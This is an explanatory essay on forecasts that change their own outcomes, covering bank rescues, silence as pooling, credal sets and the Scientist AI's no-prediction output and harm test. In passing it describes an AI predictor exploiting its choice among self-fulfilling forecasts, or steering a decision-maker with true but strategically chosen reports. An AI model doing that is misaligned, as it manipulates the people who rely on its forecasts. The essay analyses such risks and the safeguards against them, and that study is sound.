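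The public also has to reach 0.5, which it can do by learning from past cases but not by reasoning step by step from the silence. If it started from 0.4, such reasoning would move its estimate to 0.65, then to 0.275, and then back and forth between 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose instead that the public sets b equal to the failure rate among all silent cases so far. More banks fail than b predicts when b is too low, and fewer when b is too high, so new cases tend to move the average toward 0.5. Each new case also moves the average by less than the one before, so the estimate settles there.

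### What the public must not know

The estimate of 0.5 is correct only if the people who hold it cannot tell which bank has which threshold. The supervisors can know their own thresholds without making the estimate incorrect, because their rule makes them act on the public's estimate. If each supervisor acted on her own estimate instead, she would know too much about her bank to estimate 0.5, and no other estimate would be correct either.

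Partial knowledge does less damage than one might expect. It splits the pool into smaller pools, each with its own self-consistent estimate:

| What the public knows about a bank's threshold | Self-consistent estimate | Share of these banks rescued |
|---|---|---|
| between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% |
| between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.425 | 62.5% |
| between 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.575 | 37.5% |
| between 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.5 | 50% |
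| exactly 0.5 | none | – |

A pool with thresholds between 0.495 and 0.505 has the same average reaction as the single supervisor whose chance of stepping in rose steadily over that range. The public's uncertainty about a sharp cutoff therefore smooths the curve just as a more gradual supervisor would. The problem of precision also returns, because the solution becomes harder to hit as that uncertainty shrinks, although one exists until the public knows the threshold exactly.

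The supervisors' decisions also have to be final. Once depositors see a rescue, they know the bank's chance of failure is 0.2. If a supervisor then had to withdraw because b had fallen below her threshold, the old cycle would start again.

### Thresholds that bunch together

The average reaction is continuous only if no sizeable share of the supervisors has the same threshold. Suppose a fraction a of them have a threshold of exactly 0.5, and the rest are spread evenly as before. If b is 0.5, these supervisors do nothing, and the average probability of failure is 0.5 + 0.3a. If b is slightly higher, they all step in, and the average drops to about 0.5 - 0.3a. The average jumps from above b to below b without ever equaling it, so no estimate is self-consistent.

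If a fraction a of the supervisors are at 0.5, the best estimate is off by 0.3a, so a small bunch does little harm. The error is 0.03 if a tenth of them are at 0.5, and it rises to 0.3, the same as for the original bank, if all of them are.

The position of the bunch also matters. If a fifth of the supervisors have a threshold of 0.6, an estimate of about 0.527 is still self-consistent, because the curve meets the diagonal below the jump at 0.6. A bunch at 0.6 removes the solution only if it contains more than five-ninths of the supervisors.

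Bunching at the wrong place is a realistic worry, though, because supervisors under the same statute may all have the same trigger, and one half is an obvious number for a legislator to choose.

### Which cases the silence covers

A predictor may abstain for reasons other than the lack of a self-consistent number. For example, it may have no data, and a public unsure whether the predictor knows anything has to include that possibility in its average.

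Suppose that half of the silent cases are banks that fail with probability 0.1 whatever anyone believes. The average probability of failure is then

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (1.25 - 1.5b) = 0.675 - 0.75b,

and the self-consistent estimate falls from 0.5 to about 0.386. The safe banks make the public less worried about all the silent cases, at the expense of the banks that need a rescue. Only about 21% of those now get one, and their average probability of failure rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the added banks instead failed with probability 0.9 regardless, the estimate would be 0.614, and about 79% of the others would get a rescue. By choosing which other cases to abstain on, a predictor can change the number of rescues without publishing anything.

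The public also needs to know the composition of the pool. If it believed every silent case was a bank with a threshold, it would keep its estimate at 0.5, but only 30% of the banks in the mixed pool would fail.

Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, studies a platform that chooses which cases its silence covers. Before a forecaster revises her forecast, the platform may show her a colleague's. Seeing that the colleague agrees can encourage her to disregard new evidence, because standing by a forecast that proves right helps her reputation. She learns nothing from silence if the platform never discloses anything, but if it discloses some agreements and no disagreements, silence becomes evidence that the colleague disagreed. For instance, if colleagues agree 60% of the time and the platform discloses half of the agreements, silence raises the chance of disagreement from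 40% to 57%.

If the platform discloses every agreement, silence always means disagreement and no longer covers different cases. With two colleagues, it can disclose only unanimous agreement, so the forecaster can't tell from a silence whether one or both disagreed. Lukyanov gives conditions under which the best policy with one colleague is to disclose just enough agreements that the forecaster follows conflicting evidence after a silence. The benefit over full disclosure is modest, at about three more correct decisions per thousand in one illustrative case.

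### Would announcing 0.5 every time do as well?

The predictor could also announce 0.5 for every bank without a self-consistent forecast. If the public knew this, b would be 0.5, half of the supervisors would step in, and half of the banks would fail. Any fixed phrase would have the same effect. The consistent average therefore comes from pooling, and silence is only one way to pool.

One can reply that the predictor expects each of these banks to fail with probability 0.2 or 0.8, so announcing 0.5 would misstate its view every time. Abstaining lets it pool the cases without making a false statement.

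This is a good reason for an honest predictor to prefer silence to a constant number, but it does not make silence necessary. The predictor could instead say that half of the banks without individual forecasts will fail. That statement stays true after publication, because an estimate of 0.5 leads to an average of 0.5. It also tells the public the number directly, which is useful when there is no record of earlier silences to learn from.

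A predictor that did not know the thresholds could announce 0.5 for each bank as its real estimate. In this example, a poorly informed predictor therefore has a correct public forecast and a well-informed one does not. Jordan showed that in exchange economies, a correct public prediction may exist only if it rests on very narrow data. The banks are not an exchange economy, so they only illustrate the idea that extra data can make a correct prediction impossible. Abstaining lets a well-informed predictor keep some of the damaging data out of its public output, but not all of it. The predictor uses the thresholds to decide when to abstain, so a public that knows its policy can infer that a silent case has a threshold between 0.2 and 0.8.

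### Why the pool might unravel

Economists have a general argument that pools of this kind do not last. Suppose five banks have fixed failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and each can open its books to depositors and wants to look safe. If all five keep their books closed, depositors put each bank's chance of failure at 0.3. The two safest banks do better by opening their books. The average of the rest is then 0.4, so the bank at 0.3 opens its books too, and the average rises to 0.45. The bank at 0.4 follows, and depositors then know that the last silent bank is the riskiest. This process is called unravelling.

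Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this for a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity he sells. The salesman may be vague about his product but may not lie, and the buyer can detect any withholding. He can always report the exact truth, so he will be vague only if that leaves the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the true one. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so if the estimates are never too low, they can't be too high either. The buyer therefore ends up knowing everything relevant. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

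The argument does apply to the safe banks in the mixed pool. The predictor can announce 0.1 for each of them, and the announcement comes true. They are then no longer among the silent cases, and the estimate for the remaining banks rises from 0.386 back to 0.5.

At that point the unravelling stops, because any separate forecast for one of the remaining banks makes itself wrong, as it did for the original bank. Milgrom's salesman can always report the truth because his report does not change the quality of his product. The predictor cannot do the same for these banks, because its forecast changes what happens to them.

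The predictor could still publish the thresholds, which publication does not change. But the public would then know exactly which bank it was dealing with, and no estimate for that bank would be correct. A predictor that wants the public to have consistent beliefs has no reason to publish the thresholds.

Others might have a reason to leak the predictor's private forecast. The owners of a bank with a threshold of 0.6, for example, get no rescue if the predictor stays silent. If they obtain its private forecast of 0.8 and leak it to a public that takes it at face value, the supervisor has to rescue their bank, and the owners don't mind that the forecast turns out to be wrong.

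If every bank without a rescue did the same, only banks with thresholds below 0.5 would remain in the pool, and its self-consistent estimate would fall to 0.425. Banks with thresholds between 0.425 and 0.5 would then lose their rescues, and their owners would have the same reason to leak. The estimate would fall to about 0.386, then 0.363, and so on towards 0.3. After watching this happen, the public would presumably stop believing the leaks. But the pool is secure only if the predictor controls its private forecasts and gives accuracy more weight than who gets a rescue.

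### A price that cannot keep a secret

If a market price replaced the survey of depositors, even a discreet predictor could not keep the cases pooled. Suppose b is the price of a contract that pays 1 if a particular bank fails, and some traders know that the bank's supervisor has a threshold of 0.4. At a price of 0.5, they expect a rescue, so the contract is worth 0.2 to them and they sell. At 0.4 or below, they expect no rescue, so the contract is worth 0.8 to them and they buy.

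Economists met this difficulty when studying rational expectations equilibrium, in which supply equals demand when all traders have drawn the correct conclusions from the prices. In *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, Allen and Jordan (1998) trace the problem of whether such an equilibrium exists to Grunberg and Modigliani (1954).

The best-known case without such an equilibrium comes from *A note on "fulfilled expectations" equilibria* (Kreps, 1977). *Bayesian–Walrasian equilibria* (Balder and Yannelis, 2009) describes a version with two traders, two goods and two equally likely states of the world. The traders each own 1.5 units of each good, and each spends a fixed amount of the second good on the first, whatever the price. In state 1, trader A wants to spend 1 and trader B wants to spend 2. In state 2, A wants to spend 2 and B wants to spend 1. A knows the state, but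 B can learn it only from the price.

- Suppose the price differs between the states. Trader B then learns the state, and the two traders together spend 3 in either state. There are 3 units of the first good, so its price is 1 in both states, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose the price is the same in both states. Trader B learns nothing and spends the average, 1.5. Total spending is 2.5 in state 1 and 3.5 in state 2, so the price is 0.83 in one and 1.17 in the other, which is again a contradiction.

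Glycopantis, Muir and Yannelis (2005) report in *Non-implementation of rational expectations as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium* that neither a fully revealing nor a non-revealing equilibrium exists. Expecting either one produces the other, as with the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 for the original bank. Pooling would require one price for both states, but trader A's purchases make the prices differ.

Balder and Yannelis avoid the problem by weakening the definition of equilibrium. In their version, trader B infers nothing from the actual price and plans for the average of the two possible prices. An equilibrium then exists, but the market clears only on average. Demand for each good falls short of supply by about 0.007 units in state 1 and exceeds it by the same amount in state 2. Similarly, the public's estimate of 0.5 was right about the banks only on average.

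A small change in the numbers can restore an equilibrium in Kreps's example, but a small change in the cutoff does not restore one in the original bank example. If Kreps's trader B wanted to spend 2.1 instead of 2 in state 1, the fully informed prices would be 1.03 and 1, so trader B could tell the states apart and an equilibrium would exist. Allen and Jordan survey theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, fully revealing equilibria exist in all but exceptional economies of this smooth kind.

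### A market maker who posts no price

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies prices that trigger an intervention, and bank supervision is one of its main applications. Goldstein explained the problem to Knowledge at Wharton using Citibank as an example. Regulators want to see a very low price before they step in, but if the market expects them to step in, the price may go up.

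Suppose a bank's expected cash flow is θ without intervention, and its supervisor can add 10 to it by intervening. Intervening is costly for her, so she wants to do it only if θ is below 50. She cannot observe θ, but traders can, and they trade a security worth the bank's expected cash flow. If θ is 45 and traders expect her to intervene, the price is 55. If θ is 55 and they expect her not to, the price is also 55. She therefore cannot tell from a price of 55 whether to intervene.

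There is no equilibrium if she has only the price to guide her. If two values of θ had the same price, she would act the same way in both cases, but the security would be worth different amounts, so the prices would have to differ. Each value of θ would therefore need its own price. But then she could infer θ from the price and act as she wished, which would give θ = 45 and θ = 55 the same price.

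Her own information can restore the equilibrium. If her estimate of θ is always off by less than 5, she can tell 45 from 55, and combining the estimate with the price gives her the exact value. Bond and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists if her estimate is too imprecise. A second security that pays out if she intervenes would also solve the problem, because its price would show whether the first security's price of 55 includes an intervention.

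Some evidence suggests that expected interventions affect prices. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor examination results. Informed traders may also choose not to reveal what they know. In a model by Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017), the possibility of intervention makes private information about a bad state less valuable, so investors who have it are reluctant to make large trades that would reveal it.

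In an appendix, Bond and colleagues add an option that closely resembles abstention. A market maker who knows θ either posts a price at which he will buy and sell, or posts none, and the supervisor sees his choice. An equilibrium now exists even if she has no information of her own. For example, the market maker might post no price when θ is between 45 and 55, and post prices that reveal θ otherwise. Suppose θ is 48 and he posts a price anyway. If he posts 56, the supervisor concludes that the bank is sound and does nothing, so the security is worth 48 and he loses 8 when speculators sell it to him. If he posts 53, she concludes that θ is 43 and intervenes, so the security is worth 58 and he loses 5 when speculators buy it from him.

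The market maker therefore stays silent for much the same reason as the predictor. Any price he posts for a case in the pool turns out wrong and costs him money. The supervisor learns from the missing price only that θ is between 45 and 55, so she has to treat all these cases alike. She either intervenes needlessly in the banks above 50 or neglects those below it.

The range without a price can also begin at her threshold. If the market maker is silent only when θ is between 50 and 60, she infers from the missing price that she should do nothing, and she is right every time. This works because she wants to know θ, which her reaction does not change, whereas the original supervisor reacted to the probability of failure, which depended on what she did next. A predictor could have told Bond's supervisor the value of θ directly, but the market maker can only post the final value of the security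 or post nothing.

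## Reporting a set of probabilities instead of staying silent

When Bond's market maker posted no price, the supervisor could infer only that θ lay in a range. A predictor can announce such a range directly. Philosophers and statisticians use the term "credal set" for a set of probabilities that takes the place of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a common way to picture the set, as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion.

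Heitzig proposes that predictors report credal sets (sets of probabilities) when their forecasts affect the outcome. He mainly addresses cases like the depositors', where any of several numbers would come true if forecast, and an AI predictor might learn to exploit its choice among them. But his mathematics also covers the bank case, where no number would come true, and he includes silence among the possible reports.

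### Two ways to write silence as a set

Silence could stand for the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi thought that someone who refuses to give a definite probability may have judged quite clearly that the evidence doesn't support one. He called this a maximally indeterminate judgement.

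Heitzig uses the empty set, ∅, to represent a refusal to answer, which departs from the usual definition of a credal set. Levi required credal sets to be non-empty, and Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*. Heitzig includes the empty set because his method builds up an answer from the smallest possible report.

The reaction function must now be defined for every set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability that the bank fails after the predictor announces the set C. Then f({p}) is the old f(p), and f(∅) is s, the reaction to silence. The value f([0,1]) need not equal s, because a supervisor might ignore an announcement of "anything from 0 to 1" but treat silence as a warning.

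### Ranges that contain their own result

A reported set C is weakly self-consistent if it contains f(C), the probability that results from reporting C. The full range of probabilities always meets this condition, and the empty set never does. So whether silence is weakly self-consistent depends on which set it represents.

But the full range is useless as a starting point for learning. Suppose an audit produces a warning that is twice as likely for a bank that will fail as for one that will not. Someone who starts with a probability p of failure should move to 2p/(1 + p). A range of 0.2 to 0.8 then becomes roughly 0.33 to 0.89, but a range of 0 to 1 does not change, which philosophers call belief inertia.

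Narrower ranges can also be weakly self-consistent. Suppose the supervisor rescues the bank only if the range's midpoint is above 0.5. If the midpoint is 0.5 or less, she does nothing and the bank fails with probability 0.8. The range must then include 0.8, so it must extend down to 0.2 or lower to keep its midpoint from exceeding 0.5. If the midpoint is above 0.5, she rescues the bank and it fails with probability 0.2. The range must then include 0.2, so it must extend beyond 0.8. The narrowest weakly self-consistent range is therefore [0.2, 0.8].

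She could also read ranges differently while treating single numbers exactly as before:

| What she compares with 50% | Narrowest weakly self-consistent range | Resulting probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| the midpoint | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| the lower end | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| the upper end | 0.2 to just above 0.5 | 0.2 |

Weak self-consistency leaves the predictor free to choose among reports with very different effects. Under the midpoint rule, it could announce 0.2 to 0.81 instead of 0.2 to 0.8. The midpoint would then be 0.505, the supervisor would rescue the bank, and the result of 0.2 would again lie in the range. The two reports are nearly identical and both are true, but the bank fails four times as often after the 0.2 to 0.8 report. A predictor that cared whether the bank survived could therefore steer the supervisor without announcing anything false.

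### Sets that contain every result and nothing else

Heitzig's stronger condition removes most of this freedom. People may act on only part of a report, as when a newspaper prints just the upper end of a range. A set C is strongly self-consistent if it equals the set of all results of acting on any part of it:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set must include every such result and nothing else. The range [0.2, 0.8] fails for the bank because acting on its parts never leads to a failure probability of, say, 0.37. The full range fails for the same reason.

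To show that strongly self-consistent sets always exist, Heitzig defines an operator F that takes a set C to the set of all results of acting on its subsets, so that F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}. A strongly self-consistent set is a fixed point of F. Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because every subset of C is also a subset of the larger set. Operators with this property are called monotone, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that they have fixed points.

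The theorem applies to complete lattices, which are ordered collections in which any group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The subsets of [0,1] form one, with intersections as lower bounds and unions as upper bounds. For this case the proof is short:

1. Call a set C closed under F if F(C) ⊆ C. The full range [0,1] is closed under F, so at least one such set exists. Let M be the intersection of all of them.
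2. M lies inside every closed set C, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(M) lies inside every closed set, it also lies inside their intersection, M.
3. Applying F to both sides of F(M) ⊆ M gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is itself closed under F. But M lies inside every closed set, so M ⊆ F(M), and therefore F(M) = M.

M is also the least fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point contains it. Heitzig has the predictor report M, so the predictor has no choice to make.

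The proof does not use continuity. A single-number forecast is self-consistent only where the curve meets the diagonal, and a jump can carry the curve past the diagonal without meeting it. A set can contain the results from both sides of the jump, so it does not need a point in between. The result is weaker, however, because the theorem guarantees a self-consistent set but not a small one.

### How silence enters every answer

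The empty set's only subset is itself. So F(∅) = {f(∅)} = {s}, which is not empty, and a refusal to answer is never a fixed point. This agrees with the earlier finding that adding ⊥ to the list of forecasts does not solve F(r) = r.

But the empty set is also a subset of every other set, so any strongly self-consistent set must contain s, the result of acting on the empty set. Every answer the predictor can give therefore includes the reaction to silence, even though it can never report silence itself.

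For the bank, starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes gives the least fixed point. The table uses the midpoint rule and two values of s. In one case, the supervisor tosses a coin when she hears nothing, and in the other, she does nothing.

| Step | Set if s = 0.5 | Set if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {0.5} | {0.8} |
| 2 | {0.5, 0.8} | {0.2, 0.8} |
| 3 | {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} | {0.2, 0.8} |
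| 4 | {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} | {0.2, 0.8} |

In the first case, silence leads to a probability of 0.5. Acting on 0.5 means no rescue, which adds 0.8 to the set, and acting on 0.8 means a rescue, which adds 0.2. Acting on any part of {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} adds no new probabilities.

The midpoint rule does not matter here. If every non-empty report leads either to a definite rescue or to no rescue, the only strongly self-consistent set is {0.2, 0.8} together with s, so the choice between 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.81 no longer arises.

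If the predictor announces {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}, the midpoint of the range is 0.5, the supervisor does nothing, and the bank fails with probability 0.8. The report is true, but its 0.5 describes only what would have happened if the predictor had stayed silent. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because their premise is false once someone has read the answer, and the same objection applies to the 0.5 in his own set.

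The other two members of the set are the probabilities of failure with and without a rescue, but the set doesn't show which is which. The supervisor would therefore learn more from two separate forecasts, one that assumes a rescue and one that assumes no rescue.

The method works much better for the depositors, who run if the forecast is one half or higher. If they stay calm when they hear nothing, s is 0.2, and {0.2} is already a fixed point. If silence makes them run, the answer is {0.8}. Heitzig's rule thus picks one of the two correct forecasts without leaving the choice to the predictor, which abstention could not do. But the choice doesn't depend on which outcome is better. If silence would cause a panic, the predictor must report {0.8}, even though a forecast of 0.2 would have been just as accurate and would have prevented the panic.

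### Where continuity comes back

Caprio and colleagues, who use the same theorem for sets that change over time, note that it guarantees a least fixed point, but not that applying the operator repeatedly will reach it. This makes no difference for the bank, because only three values can appear. The second bank, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and silence leads to 0.4, shows how repeated application can fail to reach the fixed point.

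Suppose the bank's depositors react to the upper limit of any set of probabilities they read. Starting from the empty set, the predictor adds 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6 but never reaching it. If depositors read the whole infinite set, they react to its upper limit, 0.6, and the bank fails with probability 0.6. The set doesn't contain that value, so it is not a fixed point until 0.6 is added.

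Heitzig fixes this by allowing only closed sets, which include their own limit points. He proves that if the reaction is also continuous, meaning that similar sets produce similar results, the repeated steps converge to the least fixed point. Without continuity, an answer still exists, but the predictor may have to continue even after infinitely many steps to find one.

A working predictor also needs its search to end. If it reports only ranges whose endpoints are multiples of 0.01, there are finitely many possible reports, so the search must stop. Heitzig rounds the endpoints outward, so the rounded range may be slightly too wide but is never more precise than the exact one.

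### From the baseline to an equilibrium

Heitzig's most readable result concerns reports that have to be intervals. It requires three things:

- The reaction to single numbers is continuous.
- A higher forecast never makes the event less likely.
- Announcing a range never leads to a result outside the span of results that its individual members would produce.

Under these conditions, the smallest strongly self-consistent interval runs from s to the equilibrium reached by starting at s and repeatedly replacing each forecast with its result. For the second bank, the forecasts climb from 0.4 towards 0.6, so the interval is [0.4, 0.6].

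Any strongly self-consistent interval contains s, so it also contains f(s), f(f(s)) and so on. Because higher forecasts never lower the result, this sequence of forecasts moves in only one direction. It therefore approaches a limit, which is a fixed point of f by continuity. A closed interval that contains the sequence also contains its limit, and every forecast in the interval from s to the limit produces a result in that interval.

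This makes the answer easy to explain to the people who receive it, because one end is what would happen if they heard nothing and the other is where their reactions would eventually settle. But a plain forecast of 0.6 would have come true for the second bank. Heitzig's condition excludes {0.6} only because silence leads to 0.4. Once the predictor has announced [0.4, 0.6], the probability of failure must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so the lower half of the announced range is no longer possible.

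The theorem also does not cover the original bank, whose reaction is contrarian and has a jump. The theorem's conditions already imply that some single probability is self-consistent, so the simple formula is available only where the predictor could have reported that probability instead of a set.

A related result does cover the milder supervisor, who rescues the bank with a probability equal to the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p. If she reacts to the midpoint of a range and does nothing after silence, the successive forecasts are 0.8, 0.32, 0.608 and so on. They alternate above and below 0.5, getting closer each time. The result gives the smallest interval that contains them all, [0.32, 0.8], which is nearly half the width of the full range, even though a single forecast of 0.5 would have been correct.

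### The start-up and its three correct forecasts

In Heitzig's start-up example, silence leads to success with probability 0.4, and the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the predictor repeatedly replaces its forecast with the success probability that forecast would produce, it ends up at 0.1 from any starting point below 0.8 and at 0.9 from any starting point above 0.8.

Heitzig also assumes that vague reports unsettle the founder and pull the outcome back towards 0.4. For a range with midpoint m and width w, the probability of success is

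(1 - 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

For example, if she reads "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9", then m is 0.5 and w is 0.8. Since f(0.5) is about 0.42, she succeeds with probability 0.41.

Without the restriction to intervals, the least fixed point consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. If the predictor may report only intervals, the answer is [0.1, 0.4], and announcing it gives the start-up about a 22% chance. Neither set includes 0.8 or 0.9, although a forecast of 0.9 would have come true.

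Heitzig therefore considers a more even-handed rule, under which the predictor reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains s and every self-consistent number. For the start-up, this gives [0.1, 0.9]. He regards the choice between the two rules as a real modelling decision, which someone other than the predictor has to make.

The least set can also depend sharply on the reaction to silence. Suppose the founder reacts only to the midpoint, with no pull from vagueness. If silence leads to success with probability s = 0.79, the interval is [0.1, 0.79], but if s = 0.81, it is [0.81, 0.9]. An increase of two percentage points in s thus raises the lower end of the interval from 0.1 to 0.81, which changes the report from a warning of possible disaster to a confident forecast of success.

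Heitzig rejects the seemingly more sensible option of reporting the interval from s to the nearest stable equilibrium, because such an interval may not be strongly self-consistent. For example, with a baseline of 0.6, the nearest stable equilibrium is 0.9, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9. A founder who acts on the 0.6 alone succeeds with probability 0.54, which is outside that interval.

### Reactions to reports that nobody has made

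To apply any of these rules, the predictor must know how people would react to many reports it will never publish. Even if the ends of a range must be whole hundredths, there are 5,151 possible ranges. Under the conditions of the interval theorem, the predictor only has to follow one sequence of single forecasts, but those conditions are themselves assumptions about how people react.

The predictor might try to learn the reactions from past cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat this as a question of causal identifiability, meaning whether the data can separate a forecast's effect from other influences on the outcome. The predictor must at least record its forecasts, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that this is not enough in general. If weak banks always get high forecasts and strong banks always get low ones, nobody can tell whether a bank failed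 because of its forecast or because of its weakness. The paper also identifies conditions that make it possible to recover the effect, such as when forecasts come in discrete steps but the strength of banks varies continuously. The Wisconsin comparison of students on either side of a cutoff relied on the same idea.

A predictor that always reports a set never sees how people react to silence, so it gets no new evidence about s, even though every set it reports includes s. It could occasionally abstain at random to measure s, but people may react differently to a rare abstention from a predictor that usually answers than to one that never does.

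Small errors about the reaction can also have large effects. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies sets of possible outcomes rather than sets of probabilities. It examines when a method can guarantee that such a set will contain the true outcome with a stated frequency once retraining has settled down. If the reaction can change as much as the forecast does, no method with a limited number of observations can guarantee this for every such reaction and still rule out any outcome.

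Their proof uses two nearly identical reactions. In the first, the event is always slightly more likely than the forecast, up to a ceiling near 1. In the second, it is always slightly less likely, down to a floor near 0. Heitzig's interval theorem applies to both. If silence leads to a probability of 0.5 and the small difference is 0.001, his rule gives [0.5, 0.999] for the first reaction and [0.001, 0.5] for the second. After a forecast of 0.5, the event has a probability of 0.501 under the first reaction and 0.499 under the second, and telling them apart reliably would take hundreds of thousands of such cases.

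### An audience that wants one number

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should report ranges when their data and credible assumptions support nothing more exact. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he writes that some scientists are comfortable reporting ranges, but many stick to single estimates even when the basis for them is fragile. In a column for VoxEU, he retells a story about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson is said to have replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Consultants have told Manski that their clients also want a single number.

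Manski's ranges and Heitzig's have different causes. Manski's reflect ignorance, so better data or stronger assumptions can narrow them. In the bank example, the range [0.2, 0.8] comes from the supervisor's cutoff. The predictor already has all the relevant information, so further research would not narrow the range. A reader who takes its width as a sign of poor information may mistakenly ask the predictor for a more precise forecast.

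The supervisor also has to turn the range into a decision, and her rule calls for a rescue at 0.8 but not at 0.2. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide in such cases but haven't agreed on one. Whichever she adopts will determine what happens to the bank, as it did when she used the midpoint, the lower end or the upper end.

If she or a journalist reduces [0.2, 0.8] to its midpoint, readers take the forecast to be 0.5 and are off by 0.3, just as if the predictor had published 0.5.

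She might also work out from the report that, because she reacts to midpoints, she is about to do nothing. Her reasoning then goes back and forth as it did after an abstention, but every result is either 0.2 or 0.8, so the report remains true. If she gives up and tosses a coin, the probability becomes 0.5, which is in the interval but not in the two-member set {0.2, 0.8}.

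## An AI predictor with an explicit no-prediction output

The Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues, answers each question with either a single probability or the symbol "noprediction". The nonprofit LawZero's announcement of the design, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The design paper consists of requirements, arguments and proofs, and reports no experiments with a trained system.

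The possible outputs are almost exactly the enlarged report space [0,1] ∪ {⊥}, with noprediction in place of ⊥. But the predictor abstains mainly to prevent harm, and it handles self-defeating forecasts with a separate rule instead of abstaining.

### The Predictor and the Scaffold

The system has two parts. The Predictor is a trained model that answers every question with a number strictly between 0 and 1. It is trained to output the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a fixed set of data. The Scaffold is code that queries the Predictor as many times as it needs to, then returns either a number or noprediction.

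This separation keeps the Predictor from developing preferences about outcomes. Its developers must not reward it for the effects of its forecasts or use those effects to choose between versions of it. They may add observations of what a forecast caused to the data for a future training run, but not to the current one. The Scaffold may take consequences into account, but only through explicit criteria that people can audit.

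### Treating a release as an intervention

Suppose a predictor usually gives high forecasts to weak banks. A forecast of 0.9 is then evidence that a bank's books are bad. But if somebody sets the forecast to 0.9 regardless of the books, it is no longer evidence about them, though it can still frighten depositors or prompt a rescue. In causal modelling, the notation do(...) marks this kind of intervention, which fixes the value of a variable.

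Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer questions about such interventions. Write Q(y | x, do(release q)) for its probability that y happens, given the context x, if the Scaffold releases q. The intervention may change the Predictor's view of the future but not of the past. For the bank, these answers are its estimate of the reaction function:

f(q) = Q(failure | x, do(release q)), and s = Q(failure | x, do(release noprediction)).

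The Predictor can correctly answer 0.8 for a release of 0.5 and 0.2 for a release of 0.51. Each question specifies the release, so the Predictor doesn't have to work out what it is going to predict. The fixed-point problem arises only when the Scaffold has to choose a number to publish.

The Predictor still has to learn how people react. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. To estimate s, the developers would need to include some in which the Predictor abstains.

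### A consistency constraint for numbers only

For a number q that the Scaffold means to release, the design states the constraint

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

This constraint is f(q) = q, with the Predictor's estimate of f in place of the true reaction function. The paper notes that several numbers may satisfy it, or none.

The constraint doesn't cover noprediction. The system uses the Predictor's estimate of s only in the harm test, and it never checks whether an abstention is self-consistent.

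If several numbers satisfy the constraint, the Scaffold chooses among them by an audited criterion, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the depositors who run at a forecast of one half or higher, it could choose 0.2 over 0.8. If no number satisfies the constraint, the Scaffold may release one whose residual is about as small as possible. For the original bank, that number is 0.5, with a residual of 0.3.

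Abstention therefore isn't needed for consistency, but the residual rule can mislead readers. The Scaffold publishes 0.5 while the Predictor expects the bank to fail with probability 0.8, so a reader who sees only the published number is off by 0.3. The Predictor is still honest in the paper's sense, which concerns how it forms its answers, not what the Scaffold releases.

A designer could make the Scaffold abstain whenever the smallest residual is above, say, 0.05. The paper's requirements allow this, since they list residuals among the acceptable criteria for deciding what to release. The paper also recommends abstaining in safety-critical uses when the Predictor is very uncertain. Without further explanation, readers couldn't tell whether a noprediction came from a large residual, from uncertainty or from a risk of harm.

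### The harm test

The designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing q, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is after the release and how likely it is after an abstention. It compares the two on the scale of log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 - p)):

Δ(q) = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) - logit Q(H | c, do(release noprediction)).

Here c is the context available at the time, which may include earlier questions. The Scaffold outputs noprediction if Δ(q) is at least α, a threshold set in advance. If α is above zero, only an increase in the log-odds of harm can block a release.

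A threshold of 1 allows a release to multiply the odds of harm by up to e, or about 2.7. A release can pass the test if it raises the probability of harm from 0.5 after an abstention to just under 0.73, or from 0.01 to just under 0.027.

Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the paper first clips every probability to the range from ε to 1 - ε, for a fixed ε between 0 and 0.5. It clips the two probabilities, not their difference. Clipping leaves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 unchanged if ε is at most 0.2, but a much larger ε could disable the test. With ε = 0.3, for example, 0.8 is clipped to 0.7, whose log-odds are only 0.85 above those of 0.5.

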